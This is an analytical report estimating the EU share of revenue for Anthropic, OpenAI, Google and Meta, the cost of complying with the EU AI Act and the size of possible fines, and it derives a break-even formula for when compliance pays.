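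On balance, Anthropic's dependence on European users is probably greater than its EU share, since most of the largest software companies are American. But leaving the EU would not necessarily cost Anthropic the indirect sales. An American software company could keep buying Claude for its customers at home and use another developer's model in Europe. Anthropic would lose the European part of that business only if it barred its customers from offering Claude there or if they found running two models too much trouble. Some might switch to a competitor everywhere, which would lose Anthropic American revenue too. The EU share below therefore excludes these sales.

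### A range for Anthropic

The central estimate keeps the figures for 2025, with 35% of revenue from outside the US and 42% of that from the EU.

The low estimate assumes that the US share rose to 70% in 2026. Alphabet's figures make this plausible, because Google Cloud's growth seems to have come mostly from outside EMEA, and many of the companies that buy computing power for AI from Google may be similar to those that buy Claude. A rise to 70% would mean that EMEA stopped being Anthropic's fastest-growing region soon after the company announced that it was.

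The high estimate assumes that Anthropic counted a third of its marketplace sales as American wherever the customer was. Marketplace sales made up 47% of revenue in 2025, so that third was about 16% of revenue. The reported 35% non-US share would then have come entirely from the other 84%. Applying the same ratio to all revenue would put the true non-US share at 42% (35 ÷ 84).

| Step | Low | Central | High |
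|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from outside the US | 30% | 35% | 42% |
| EU part of that revenue | 30% | 42% | 53% |
| Anthropic's EU share | 9% | 15% | 22% |

The extremes are unlikely, because each requires two assumptions to be wrong in the same direction. The growth in EU revenue is much more certain than the EU share. Even if the EU share fell from 22% in 2025 to 9%, Anthropic's EU revenue would still have risen from $1.0 billion in 2025 to $3.2 billion in the twelve months to September 2026.

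### OpenAI's total revenue

Even OpenAI's worldwide revenue is uncertain. Silicon UK reports that the company took in $3.7 billion in 2024 and expected more than $12 billion in 2025. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so there is no public prospectus to check these figures against.

Press reports from autumn 2026 differ by about $20 billion on OpenAI's annual recurring revenue. Axios put it near $70 billion in late September, citing unnamed sources, while a figure attributed to the Financial Times was near $50 billion. An earlier Axios report, *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), ranked OpenAI behind Anthropic in August, which is compatible with either figure.

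The two figures may describe different months, and a few weeks of growth at these companies can add billions. They may also measure different things. Annual recurring revenue usually means the yearly value of subscriptions and continuing contracts, and can include contracts that have just begun. A run-rate also counts one-off purchases. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models on its cloud, which could add to the difference if one figure counts the full price of those sales and the other counts only OpenAI's share.

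The conflict between the two totals for OpenAI's revenue does not affect the estimate of the EU share, which is based on other evidence. But it changes the dollar value of that share by 40%, so any dollar estimate of OpenAI's EU revenue needs to show both totals.

### Users and subscriptions as a guide to OpenAI's revenue

In late 2024, most of OpenAI's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, so where its users are is a better guide to its revenue than it would be for Anthropic. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their monthly user numbers in the EU. OpenAI reported an average of about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function over the six months to September 2025.

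Over the same period, ChatGPT's worldwide audience grew from about 500 million to 800 million weekly users. The EU's share would be 18% of the midpoint, 650 million. But this compares monthly EU users with weekly worldwide users, and more people use a service in a month than in a week. If the worldwide monthly audience was a quarter to a half larger than the weekly one, the EU's share would be 12% to 15%.

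The EU count can also understate the audience, because it leaves out people who use ChatGPT without searching the web. It almost tripled from the 41 million OpenAI had reported six months earlier, while the worldwide audience grew by 60%. Much of that increase must come from more people using search rather than more Europeans using ChatGPT. The EU share of the audience could therefore be higher than 15%.

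User numbers also give the same weight to a subscriber in Munich and a free user in Manila, so they can be a misleading guide to revenue. Nearly 80% of consumer usage of Claude came from outside the US in September 2025, but only about 35% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue did. This is partly because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and subscriptions brought in only $789 million that year. Even if 80% of that subscription revenue came from abroad, only about a quarter of Anthropic's other revenue would have. Americans and American companies evidently pay much more than their share of usage would suggest. But EU residents are richer than the average ChatGPT user worldwide, so user numbers may overstate the EU's share of revenue only slightly, or even understate it.

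Spending in app stores is closer to revenue. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated in August 2025 that the US had supplied about 38% of all spending in ChatGPT's mobile app since its launch, and Germany, in second place, about 5.3%. Germany produces about 24% of the EU's GDP. If people in the other member states spent as much relative to GDP as Germans did, the EU's share would be about 22% (5.3 ÷ 0.24). If they spent half as much, it would be about 14%.

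These figures have their own biases. European app prices include value-added tax, typically around 20%, while American prices exclude sales tax. If the estimates count what users pay, the EU's share of what OpenAI receives is two or three points lower, or roughly 12% to 19%. App-store data also excludes people who subscribe through the website and companies that buy ChatGPT for their staff or pay to build OpenAI's models into their products.

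Deutsche Bank reported in October 2025 that payment data showed European spending on ChatGPT subscriptions had stalled since May. If the stall continued while sales elsewhere kept growing, the EU's share of OpenAI's revenue fell. But the data include Britain and leave out company contracts, and strong growth among business customers in EMEA could have made up for the stall. Without the size of those sales, a growth rate for OpenAI's European business would be as hard to interpret as Anthropic's claim of ninefold growth.

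User numbers and app spending together suggest that the EU supplies 12% to 22% of OpenAI's consumer revenue, with a midpoint of 17%. The best available guide to the EU share of its business revenue is the range for Anthropic. If two-thirds of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, combining the two ranges gives an EU share of total revenue of 11% in the low case, 16% in the central case and 22% in the high case.

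The two-thirds figure is an assumption, but it has little effect on the result. If only half of OpenAI's revenue came from consumers, the central estimate would still be 16%. Advertising could have a larger effect. OpenAI has begun testing adverts for people who use ChatGPT free or on a cheap plan. If most of the advertising revenue comes from the US at first, the EU share will fall even if no European cancels a subscription.

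### The two companies compared

The next table converts these shares into dollars. The worldwide totals come from company accounts or press reports, and all the EU figures are estimates.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's EU share** | 9% | 15% | 22% |
| Recognised revenue, year to September 2026 ($35.3 billion worldwide) | $3.2 billion | $5.3 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Run-rate, October 2026 ($81 billion worldwide) | $7.3 billion | $12.2 billion | $17.8 billion |
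| **OpenAI's EU share** | 11% | 16% | 22% |
| Run-rate, if $50 billion worldwide | $5.5 billion | $8.0 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Run-rate, if $70 billion worldwide | $7.7 billion | $11.2 billion | $15.4 billion |

The central estimates of the EU's share of revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI are close to those for Alphabet and Meta, which were 17% and 15% in 2025. This is partly because the estimates use GDP in similar ways, so the similarity doesn't independently confirm them. The companies differ much more in how much of their EU revenue depends on their models. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned an estimated $1.0 billion to $2.5 billion in the EU, almost all of it from Claude. Google earned an estimated $0.3 billion to $1.2 billion there from subscriptions and model access, and Meta less than $0.2 billion.

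Leaving the EU would therefore be a bigger decision for Anthropic or OpenAI than withholding a model would be for Meta. But if either company withheld only its newest model, it would lose only the customers who switched to a competitor and the extra money other customers would have paid for that model.

### Evidence that would narrow the range

As a listed company, Anthropic will have to report its revenue by geography every year. American accounting rules require companies to separate domestic from foreign revenue and to name any foreign country that supplies a significant part of it. An updated US share would test the low estimate directly, but would not separate the EU from other foreign markets. A figure for EMEA would be more useful. If Anthropic reported that EMEA supplied 23% of its revenue, and the EU made up the same proportion of that as estimated for Alphabet (53% to 66%), the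 EU share would be 12% to 15%. Anthropic would also need to explain whether it assigns marketplace sales by the address of the end customer or of the cloud company.

Short of a prospectus, the most useful document on OpenAI's EU revenue would be the accounts of its Irish subsidiary, the company that ChatGPT users in the EU sign up with. The subsidiary also serves Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland, but their combined GDP is only about 7% of the EU's, so adjusting for them would be a much smaller correction than adjusting an EMEA figure to cover only the EU. The accounts would leave out OpenAI models that Europeans buy through Microsoft. They would also be a poor guide if the subsidiary books only a fee from its American parent instead of the full price that customers pay. If the subsidiary's revenue were far below 10% of OpenAI's worldwide total, that could mean either that Europeans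 buy little or that the parent records most of the sales, and readers would need the notes on transactions within the group to tell which.

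## What compliance costs and what refusal risks

The documentation and testing that the AI Act requires probably cost Anthropic less than 1% of what it earns in the EU. Launching a model late in Europe or changing a model that customers use everywhere can cost more. A developer that refuses to comply risks a fine and the loss of its EU sales. The fine is the greater threat to Alphabet and Meta, while the lost sales are the greater threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

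### Only the extra cost counts

A developer deciding whether to stay in the EU has to compare its European profit with the costs it would save by leaving. Suppose it spends $20 million a year testing its models and writing up the results. If it would do $15 million of that work anyway, to satisfy American law or its own customers, leaving would save it only $5 million a year. Money already spent doesn't count either, because leaving would not bring it back.

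The Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which did not make this deduction, put the added cost at 6% to 10% of the investment in a high-risk system, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. A supporting study estimated up to 17%. Siegmann and Anderljung explain that the Commission called its own figure a theoretical maximum because it assumed that companies did not yet meet any of the requirements. They add that companies would pay much of the cost only once. The assessment predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

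### Documentation and legal work

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of compliance for general-purpose models based on the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version of the Act then under negotiation. The analysis used the Commission's impact assessment figures of €20,000 to €30,000 for technical documentation and about €330,000 for a quality management system, the internal procedures that keep a company in line with the rules. Together these come to about €360,000 per model, whatever the model's size.

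Other estimates are of a similar size, though they cover different duties. Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost of a high-risk system at roughly $600,000 upfront and $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours compliance would take. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $250 an hour, the first year would cost about $270,000 to $700,000. The RAISE Act estimates are weak evidence because no developer had yet complied with the law and New York later amended it.

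None of these figures covers the copyright policy or the public summary of training content that the EU requires from developers. Writing the two documents should be cheap, but the summary may help authors and publishers decide whom to sue, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the paperwork. Drafting may also become cheaper. The Institute for Law and AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI progress will lower the cost of some compliance tasks.

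### Evaluation, security and incident reporting

The Future Society assumed that developers already had teams testing their models, and that the draft would require five more people for three months. Three would be legal and operations staff on €200,000 a year, and two would be researchers on about €425,000, the highest advertised salary it found. It also assumed that testing takes a third longer for every tenfold increase in training compute. It based its estimates for outside evaluation on interviews with experts and on prices in other regulated industries. The table shows its estimates per model.

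| Training compute (operations) | Documentation and quality management | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €360,000 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €360,000 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €360,000 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Compliance takes a smaller share of the cost of larger models because chip costs grow much faster than testing costs. If the Commission's 6% to 10% applied to the largest model, compliance would cost €120 million to €200 million, around a hundred times The Future Society's estimate. That estimate is more plausible for this kind of work, but The Future Society was using it to argue for stricter rules, and the final Act differs from the draft.

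The estimate also leaves out the cost of protecting a model against theft. The Code of Practice gives no figure for the cost of compliance, only the remark that work on systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". Developers have their own strong reasons to guard a model that cost billions to train, so most security spending is probably not an extra cost of EU rules.

Even on a deliberately high estimate, the staff needed to comply with EU rules would cost Anthropic a small share of its EU revenue. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. If 100 of them worked only on EU rules, at €425,000 each, they would cost about €42 million (roughly $50 million) a year. That is 0.9% of Anthropic's EU revenue in the year to September, which was $5.3 billion on the central estimate.

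The cost of letting the Commission inspect models is harder to estimate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the same level of access as the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the inspectors do.

Developers have kept far more control over voluntary inspections. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. Three researchers spent six days in the company's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

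Inspectors can sometimes do without the most sensitive access, however. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits with varying amounts of access, data and computing power. More data and computing power helped most when measuring whether a small model treated two groups differently, but deeper access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off a response to one question as the response to another. For some tests, a developer could therefore offer the Commission more queries instead of the model's weights, although the Commission makes the final decision.

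### A later launch in the EU

The AI Act requires developers to finish certain work before they launch a model in the EU, but they don't have to wait for the Commission's approval. The work causes no delay if they do it while preparing the American launch, but if they leave it until afterwards, they lose the extra revenue the new model would have earned in Europe in the meantime.

If the EU accounts for 15% of Anthropic's revenue, it provided about $2.5 billion of the company's $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $850 million a month. Most European customers would keep using an older Claude model if a new one were delayed. If a tenth of the EU revenue depended on having the newest model, each month of delay would cost Anthropic $85 million, more than the 100 employees would cost in a year. If only 2% depended on it, each month would cost $17 million. A tenth of Google's estimated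 EU revenue from subscriptions and model access is $10 million to $40 million a month.

The percentages are assumptions, and the true ones depend on how good competing models are. Privacy or competition law can also delay a launch, so a delay counts as a cost of the AI Act only if the Act caused it.

### Changes to the model everywhere

Some rules affect the model itself, so their cost grows with worldwide sales. A copyright policy that keeps valuable texts out of the training data, or a safety measure that makes the model refuse more requests, could make it slightly worse for every customer.

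At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year worldwide, with about $10 billion of that from the EU. A change that reduced worldwide revenue by 1% would cost it $680 million, or nearly 7% of its EU revenue. Losing 1% of sales in the EU alone would cost about $100 million.

A developer can limit such losses by training a second model for Europe. The Future Society estimated that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations requires an investment of €2.0 billion. Almost all of that is for hardware the developer can reuse, so a second version would cost much less, provided the developer had no better use for the hardware in the meantime. The developer could also keep the model out of Europe.

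It is uncertain how much of this would be an extra cost. Fear of lawsuits in the United States may lead a developer to leave out works whose owners object, and business customers may prefer the safer model. Leaving those works out to comply with EU rules could then add no cost, or even pay for itself.

### The overlap with American state laws

California passed SB 53, its law on the most capable AI models, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315 as the first state law to require independent safety audits of such models. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the main duties in the Illinois law begin a year later.

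All three states require large developers to report serious incidents and to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine bills and codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same core requirements in the Code of Practice. The next table compares the strictest EU duties with those of the three states.

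| | EU (Act and Code) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Developer's annual revenue | No threshold | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours or 15 days (accounts differ) |
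| Outside evaluation | Required by the Code, with exceptions | Optional | Optional | Annual audit from 2028 |
| Copyright policy | Required | None | None | None |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The American reporting deadlines fall to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger. For other incidents in Illinois, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the deadline as 72 hours, while CSIS gives it as 15 days. The 72-hour figure is probably more reliable because the law firm was writing about the final text. New York originally went further than California, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state later lowered its penalties and adopted California's revenue threshold.

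A developer that meets the state laws has therefore done much of the work needed to comply with EU rules, but several duties remain, including the copyright policy. The Code of Practice also requires developers to consider large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, whereas the state laws concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks, other serious crimes and loss of control over a model. The states define a catastrophe narrowly, as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

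The Hugging Face attack did not trigger California's reporting duty, according to Goyal and colleagues, because the law covers only certain grave harms and excludes catastrophic risk that arises during an evaluation. But OpenAI did file an incident report with the European Commission.

The EU's lower compute threshold may add more work than any of these differences. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI that list three models above 10²⁶ operations, all from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The count probably misses some newer models, because developers rarely publish their training compute. If a Google or Anthropic model falls between the thresholds, the EU requires testing that the three states do not.

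Developers already do some of this testing voluntarily. CSIS cites Oxford research that found much agreement between companies' own safety frameworks and the Code. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework only 49% for governance and OpenAI's 35%. CSIS also cites an index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Such scores depend on what companies publish, so they may understate companies' internal safety work. They still suggest that complying with EU rules costs the most careful developers the least.

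The overlap between US and EU requirements could also shrink. The Trump administration wants a light federal law that would override state laws on AI, and in December 2025 it set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. If the administration succeeds, developers would lose a legal reason to do much of the work that the EU requires, and the extra cost of EU rules would rise even if the rules stayed the same. A federal law with strict audits would have the opposite effect.

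### The maximum fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps a fine at 3% of a company's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For all four developers the 3% is higher, because each has turnover above €500 million.

The article does not specify what the financial year must precede. EU competition law has very similar wording, which the courts normally take to mean the year before the fine. If they do the same here, a fine in 2026 would depend on turnover in 2025. The table shows what this means for each developer, in billions of dollars. The current pace is the latest available quarter times four, except for OpenAI, where it is the range given in press reports.

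| | Revenue in 2025 | Maximum fine in 2026 | 3% of current annual pace | Estimated EU AI revenue at current pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.59 | 0.14 | 2.0 | 10 |
| OpenAI | about 12 (forecast) | 0.36 | 1.5–2.1 | 8–11 |
| Meta | 201.0 | 6.0 | 7.3 | under 0.7 |
| Alphabet | 402.8 | 12.1 | 14.4 | 1–5 |

The EU figures for Alphabet and Meta include only subscriptions and model access.

The maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's revenue, so the faster a company grows, the smaller the maximum fine is relative to its current revenue. If revenue doubles every year, the maximum is 1.5% of the current year's revenue, and if it grows tenfold, 0.3%. Anthropic's maximum fine in 2026 is about $138 million, while 3% of its revenue at the current annual pace would be more than 14 times that. Alphabet gains little from the delay because it grows much more slowly.

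Anthropic's advantage will not last long. Its 2026 revenue will be at least $50 billion if the fourth quarter is no worse than the third, so a fine in 2027 could reach $1.5 billion. The Commission can wait until then, because it has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. If the courts instead based the limit on revenue in the year before the breach, the fine for a 2026 breach would be capped at $138 million, even if the Commission imposed it in 2028.

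The difference changes the incentive to break the rules. At the 2026 limit, a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of $14 million, which is less than the high estimate of $50 million for compliance staff. At the 2027 limit, the expected cost rises to $150 million. Anthropic would also have little profit from which to pay a fine, since it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

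Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* interprets the maximum fine as 3% of the whole group's turnover, which for Alphabet includes advertising.

Actual fines may be much lower than the limit. The Commission must take into account how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments under the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### Collecting a fine from a company with few EU assets

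Authorities could seize fewer assets in the EU from Anthropic and OpenAI than from Alphabet and Meta. The EU's treaties make the Commission's fines enforceable through member states' courts, and the implementing regulation allows national authorities to collect them at the Commission's request. They have five years to collect a fine after the decision becomes final, not counting any time during which a court has suspended payment.

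The regulation does not deal with assets outside the EU. American courts have traditionally declined to enforce other countries' penalties, so the Commission could not count on collecting a fine from a bank account in California.

But if a developer keeps selling in the EU, its customers there keep owing it money, and national courts can generally order them to pay its creditor instead. At the third-quarter pace, Anthropic's EU customers spend about $28 million a day, so five days of redirected payments would cover a fine of $138 million, and less than two months of them would cover $1.5 billion. Collection would be harder if customers owed the money to another company in the group, or paid through a cloud marketplace. A developer could probably avoid paying by leaving the EU with its assets, but it would lose its sales there and could hardly return with the fine unpaid.

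### Restriction and withdrawal

The Commission can keep a model off the market faster than it can fine the developer. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, and it needs only initial evidence of a breach to do so.

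The cost of such an order depends on how many models it covers. If it shut all Claude models out of the EU, Anthropic would within two months lose as much revenue as the maximum 2027 fine, though it would save some of the cost of serving those customers. If the order covered only the newest model and a tenth of EU revenue depended on it, the loss would take about a year and a half to reach the same amount. Google and Meta would lose much less. A fine of $6.0 billion is more than eight years of Meta's AI sales in the EU, even at the upper limit of the estimate for those sales.

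A developer can keep losing sales after the order ends. A bank that has built a customer service system on Claude would have to adapt the system to another model and test it again, and might then sign a multi-year contract with the new supplier. Regulators elsewhere might also ask about the fault that led the Commission to act.

A developer that has been fined must still correct the breach or withdraw the model, and if it ignores an order, the Commission can fine it for that too. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally add up until a company obeys, but it sets no rate for them.

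## The European share at which compliance pays

If EU rules only require Anthropic to spend on staff and paperwork, the company gains by complying even if the EU supplies less than 1% of its revenue. If the rules also cut its worldwide profit by a tenth, and it could recover half of its lost European profit by selling elsewhere, the EU would have to supply more than 20% of revenue for compliance to pay. Anthropic's estimated EU share is about 15%, between these two thresholds, so whether complying pays depends mostly on how much EU rules affect the product outside Europe.

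### Deriving the break-even share

The calculation uses six quantities:

- R is the developer's worldwide revenue per year.
- m is its contribution margin.
- s is its EU share of revenue.
- K is the yearly cost of complying that it would save by leaving the EU.
- g is the fraction of worldwide profit it loses if EU rules change or delay the product everywhere.
- r is the fraction of its lost EU profit that it recovers by selling the freed computing capacity to customers elsewhere.

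Profit here means mR. It doesn't subtract research, offices and other costs that the developer would pay whether or not it sold in Europe.

A developer that complies keeps its European customers, but it loses a fraction g of its profit and pays K:

Profit from complying = mR(1 − g) − K

A developer that leaves gives up its EU profit, which is smR, and recovers a fraction r of it:

Profit from leaving = mR(1 − s(1 − r))

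Complying pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Subtracting mR from both sides and dividing by mR gives s(1 − r) ≥ g + K/(mR), so the condition is:

s ≥ (g + K/(mR)) / (1 − r)

The right-hand side is the break-even share. Its numerator is the cost of complying as a fraction of worldwide profit, and its denominator is the fraction of EU profit the developer cannot replace. If r is 1, the developer can replace all of its EU profit, and no EU share is large enough to make a costly rule worth following.

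In dollars, the developer complies if the European profit it cannot replace is at least K plus the worldwide loss from changing the product. If g is zero, worldwide revenue drops out of the comparison, and income from outside Europe weakens the EU's influence only if it comes with a higher r. If g is above zero, complying costs more with every dollar the developer earns elsewhere.

### An illustrative example

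The example sets R at $68 billion, four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It sets m at 45% and K at $100 million, twice the high estimate for compliance staff. The revenue and the costs behind the margin come from Anthropic's accounts, while K, g and r are assumptions.

The right profit margin to use depends on which costs Anthropic would avoid by leaving Europe. In the first half of 2026, the company kept about 85% of its revenue after the cost of running Claude for customers, and 66% after partner fees and marketing, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Subtracting all spending on computing, including research, leaves 45%, based on figures in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

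The 66% figure is closest to a contribution margin, because Anthropic would still train the same models for its other customers if it left Europe. Using 45% instead raises the break-even share a little, which favours leaving, and allows for falling margins. Financial Express reports that computing costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026. That implies a total of $18.8 billion, including $9.8 billion in the third quarter. On that basis, computing used 58% of that quarter's revenue, leaving 42%.

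With these inputs, worldwide profit is $30.6 billion a year and K is 0.33% of it. The table shows four combinations of g and r.

| g | r | Calculation | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0 | 5% + 0.33% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 50% | (5% + 0.33%) ÷ 0.5 | 10.7% |
| 10% | 50% | (10% + 0.33%) ÷ 0.5 | 20.7% |

At an EU share of 15%, Anthropic's EU profit would be $4.6 billion a year. If it left the EU and replaced half of that profit by reselling the capacity, it would lose $2.3 billion a year. If g is 5%, complying costs $1.6 billion, so staying is more profitable even if Anthropic could resell the capacity. If g is 10%, complying costs $3.2 billion, so Anthropic would earn about $0.9 billion more by leaving and reselling the capacity.

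### Varying the inputs

The next table changes one input at a time from the case where g is 5%, r is 50% and the break-even share is 10.7%.

| Input | Value in the example | Lower value | Break-even share | Higher value | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | $68 billion | $35.3 billion | 11.3% | $81 billion | 10.5% |
| m | 45% | 20% | 11.5% | 85% | 10.3% |
| K | $100 million | $10 million | 10.1% | $500 million | 13.3% |
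| g | 5% | 1% | 2.7% | 10% | 20.7% |
| r | 50% | 0 | 5.3% | 75% | 21.3% |

The lower value for R is Anthropic's recognised revenue in the year to September, and the higher one is its run-rate in October. The break-even share barely depends on which value is used or on the margin, because both affect it only through K, which is small compared with Anthropic's profit. K would have to reach about $765 million a year to raise the break-even share to 15%.

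The size of g matters much more, and nobody has measured it. One way to judge it is to estimate how long a worldwide delay would have to last to cost Anthropic 5% of a year's profit. According to the prospectus, as quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), models released in the six months to September supplied over 80% of third-quarter revenue. If a delay cost Anthropic all of that 80%, about three weeks of delay a year would be enough. But most customers would keep using an older model. If only a tenth of revenue depended on having the newest one, the delay would have to last six months.

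The AI Act doesn't make developers wait for approval, so it is unlikely to cause a six-month delay everywhere. A government can still interrupt sales worldwide. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for all customers to be sure of complying (Reuters, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). The department later lifted the restrictions. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the following quarter, so the interruption did no obvious lasting damage, though revenue might have grown faster without it.

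Lower prices would also raise g. If a safety measure made Claude slightly less useful and Anthropic cut its prices by 1% to keep selling the same amount, its costs would not change, so at a margin of 45% its profit would fall by 2.2%. A price cut of 2.25% would be enough to bring g to 5%.

r depends on whether Anthropic has customers waiting. The company says that demand exceeds its computing capacity, which points to a high r. To replace all of its European sales, it would have to sell 18% more to customers elsewhere (15 ÷ 85). Only sales that it would otherwise have turned down for lack of capacity count toward that 18%, so the fast growth it would have had anyway doesn't raise r.

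Scarce capacity also lowers g. Suppose a change required by EU rules drives away customers who supply 10% of worldwide profit. If Anthropic can replace half of that profit by serving customers who were waiting, g is 5%. A g of 10% with an r of 50% therefore means the change drove away customers who supplied 20% of worldwide profit. EU rules are unlikely to do that much damage, so the break-even share of 20.7% is an extreme case. That share is more plausible if the loss comes from lower prices, since new customers would pay the lower prices too.

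### The four developers compared

Google and Meta can withhold their models from the EU and still sell adverts there, so the table gives two results from the formula for each company, one for subscriptions and model access alone and one for the whole company.

All rows use a margin of 45% and a K of $100 million. In the whole-company rows, the 5% loss applies only to profit from subscriptions and model access, because a change to Gemini or Muse Spark would not make existing adverts less profitable. The EU shares are the ranges estimated from company accounts, user numbers and GDP.

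| Choice other than complying | Worldwide revenue per year | Estimated EU share | Break-even share, g = r = 0 | Break-even share, g = 5% | Break-even share, g = 5%, r = 50% | Deciding input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leaves the EU | $68 billion | 9–22% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 10.7% | g |
| OpenAI leaves the EU | $50–70 billion | 11–22% | 0.3–0.4% | 5.3–5.4% | 10.6–10.9% | g |
| Google withholds its models | $8–28 billion | 14–18% | 0.8–2.9% | 5.8–7.9% | 11.6–15.8% | s |
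| Meta withholds its models | under $4 billion | 13–17% | over 5.5% | over 10.5% | over 21% | R |
| Alphabet leaves the EU | $479 billion | 14–18% | 0.05% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.3–0.7% | none |
| Meta leaves the EU | $243 billion | 13–17% | 0.1% | under 0.2% | under 0.4% | none |

**Anthropic** gains by complying in most of these cases. Leaving would be more profitable only if its EU share were near the bottom of its range and r were 50%. At that r, complying pays as long as g is below 7.2% for the central share of 15%, or below 4.2% for a share of 9%. If EU rules cost the company only 1% of its worldwide profit, complying would pay even at a 9% share, unless the company could replace more than 85% of its EU profit.

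**OpenAI** is in nearly the same position, and complying pays at its central share as long as g is below about 7.6%. Its margin is less certain. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relays press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Those costs include research, so the contribution margin can't be calculated from them. Even at a margin of 20% and revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI's break-even share in the hardest case would rise only from 10.9% to 12%.

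**Google** would comply unless g and r were both high. Its EU share is the weakest input and may be lower for AI products, because Google Cloud seems to have grown mostly outside Europe. If the share were 10% and g were 5%, complying would still pay with r at zero, but not with r at 50%.

Meta is the only one of the four companies for which fixed costs could determine whether compliance pays. If its AI products earn $1 billion a year worldwide, a K of $100 million alone raises the break-even share to 22%, more than Meta's estimated EU share. At an EU share of 15%, Meta would need about $1.5 billion in AI revenue to cover K. But K may be much smaller for a company with few models. If it were $10 million, the break-even share at $1 billion of revenue would be 2.2%.

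Meta's result would also change if its advertising came to depend on its newest models. At a 45% margin, losing 5% of its EU revenue would then reduce its annual profit by $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion, at least seven times K.

For Alphabet and Meta as whole companies, leaving the EU would not be profitable under any plausible inputs. If the AI Act were the only reason to leave, Alphabet would still gain by staying even if its EU share fell to 1%.

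### Staying and breaking the rules

A developer that breaks the rules saves K and avoids the worldwide loss, at least until the Commission acts. In the example with g at 5%, this saves Anthropic $1.6 billion a year. A fine deters the developer only if the maximum fine, multiplied by the chance of paying it in a given year, is larger than this saving.

The next table shows how high that chance must be. OpenAI's maximum fine in 2026 is 3% of $13.07 billion, or $0.39 billion, which is slightly higher than the earlier revenue forecast implied. For Google and Meta, the product losses again include only subscriptions and model access.

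| | Maximum fine | Chance needed if g = 0 | Chance needed if g = 1% | Chance needed if g = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fined in 2026 | $0.14 billion | 73% | over 100% | over 100% |
| Anthropic, fined in 2027 | $1.5 billion | 7% | 27% | over 100% |
| OpenAI, fined in 2026 | $0.39 billion | 26% | 83% or more | over 100% |
| Google, fined in 2026 | $12.1 billion | 1% | 1–2% | 2–6% |
| Meta, fined in 2026 | $6.0 billion | 2% | 2% | at most 3% |

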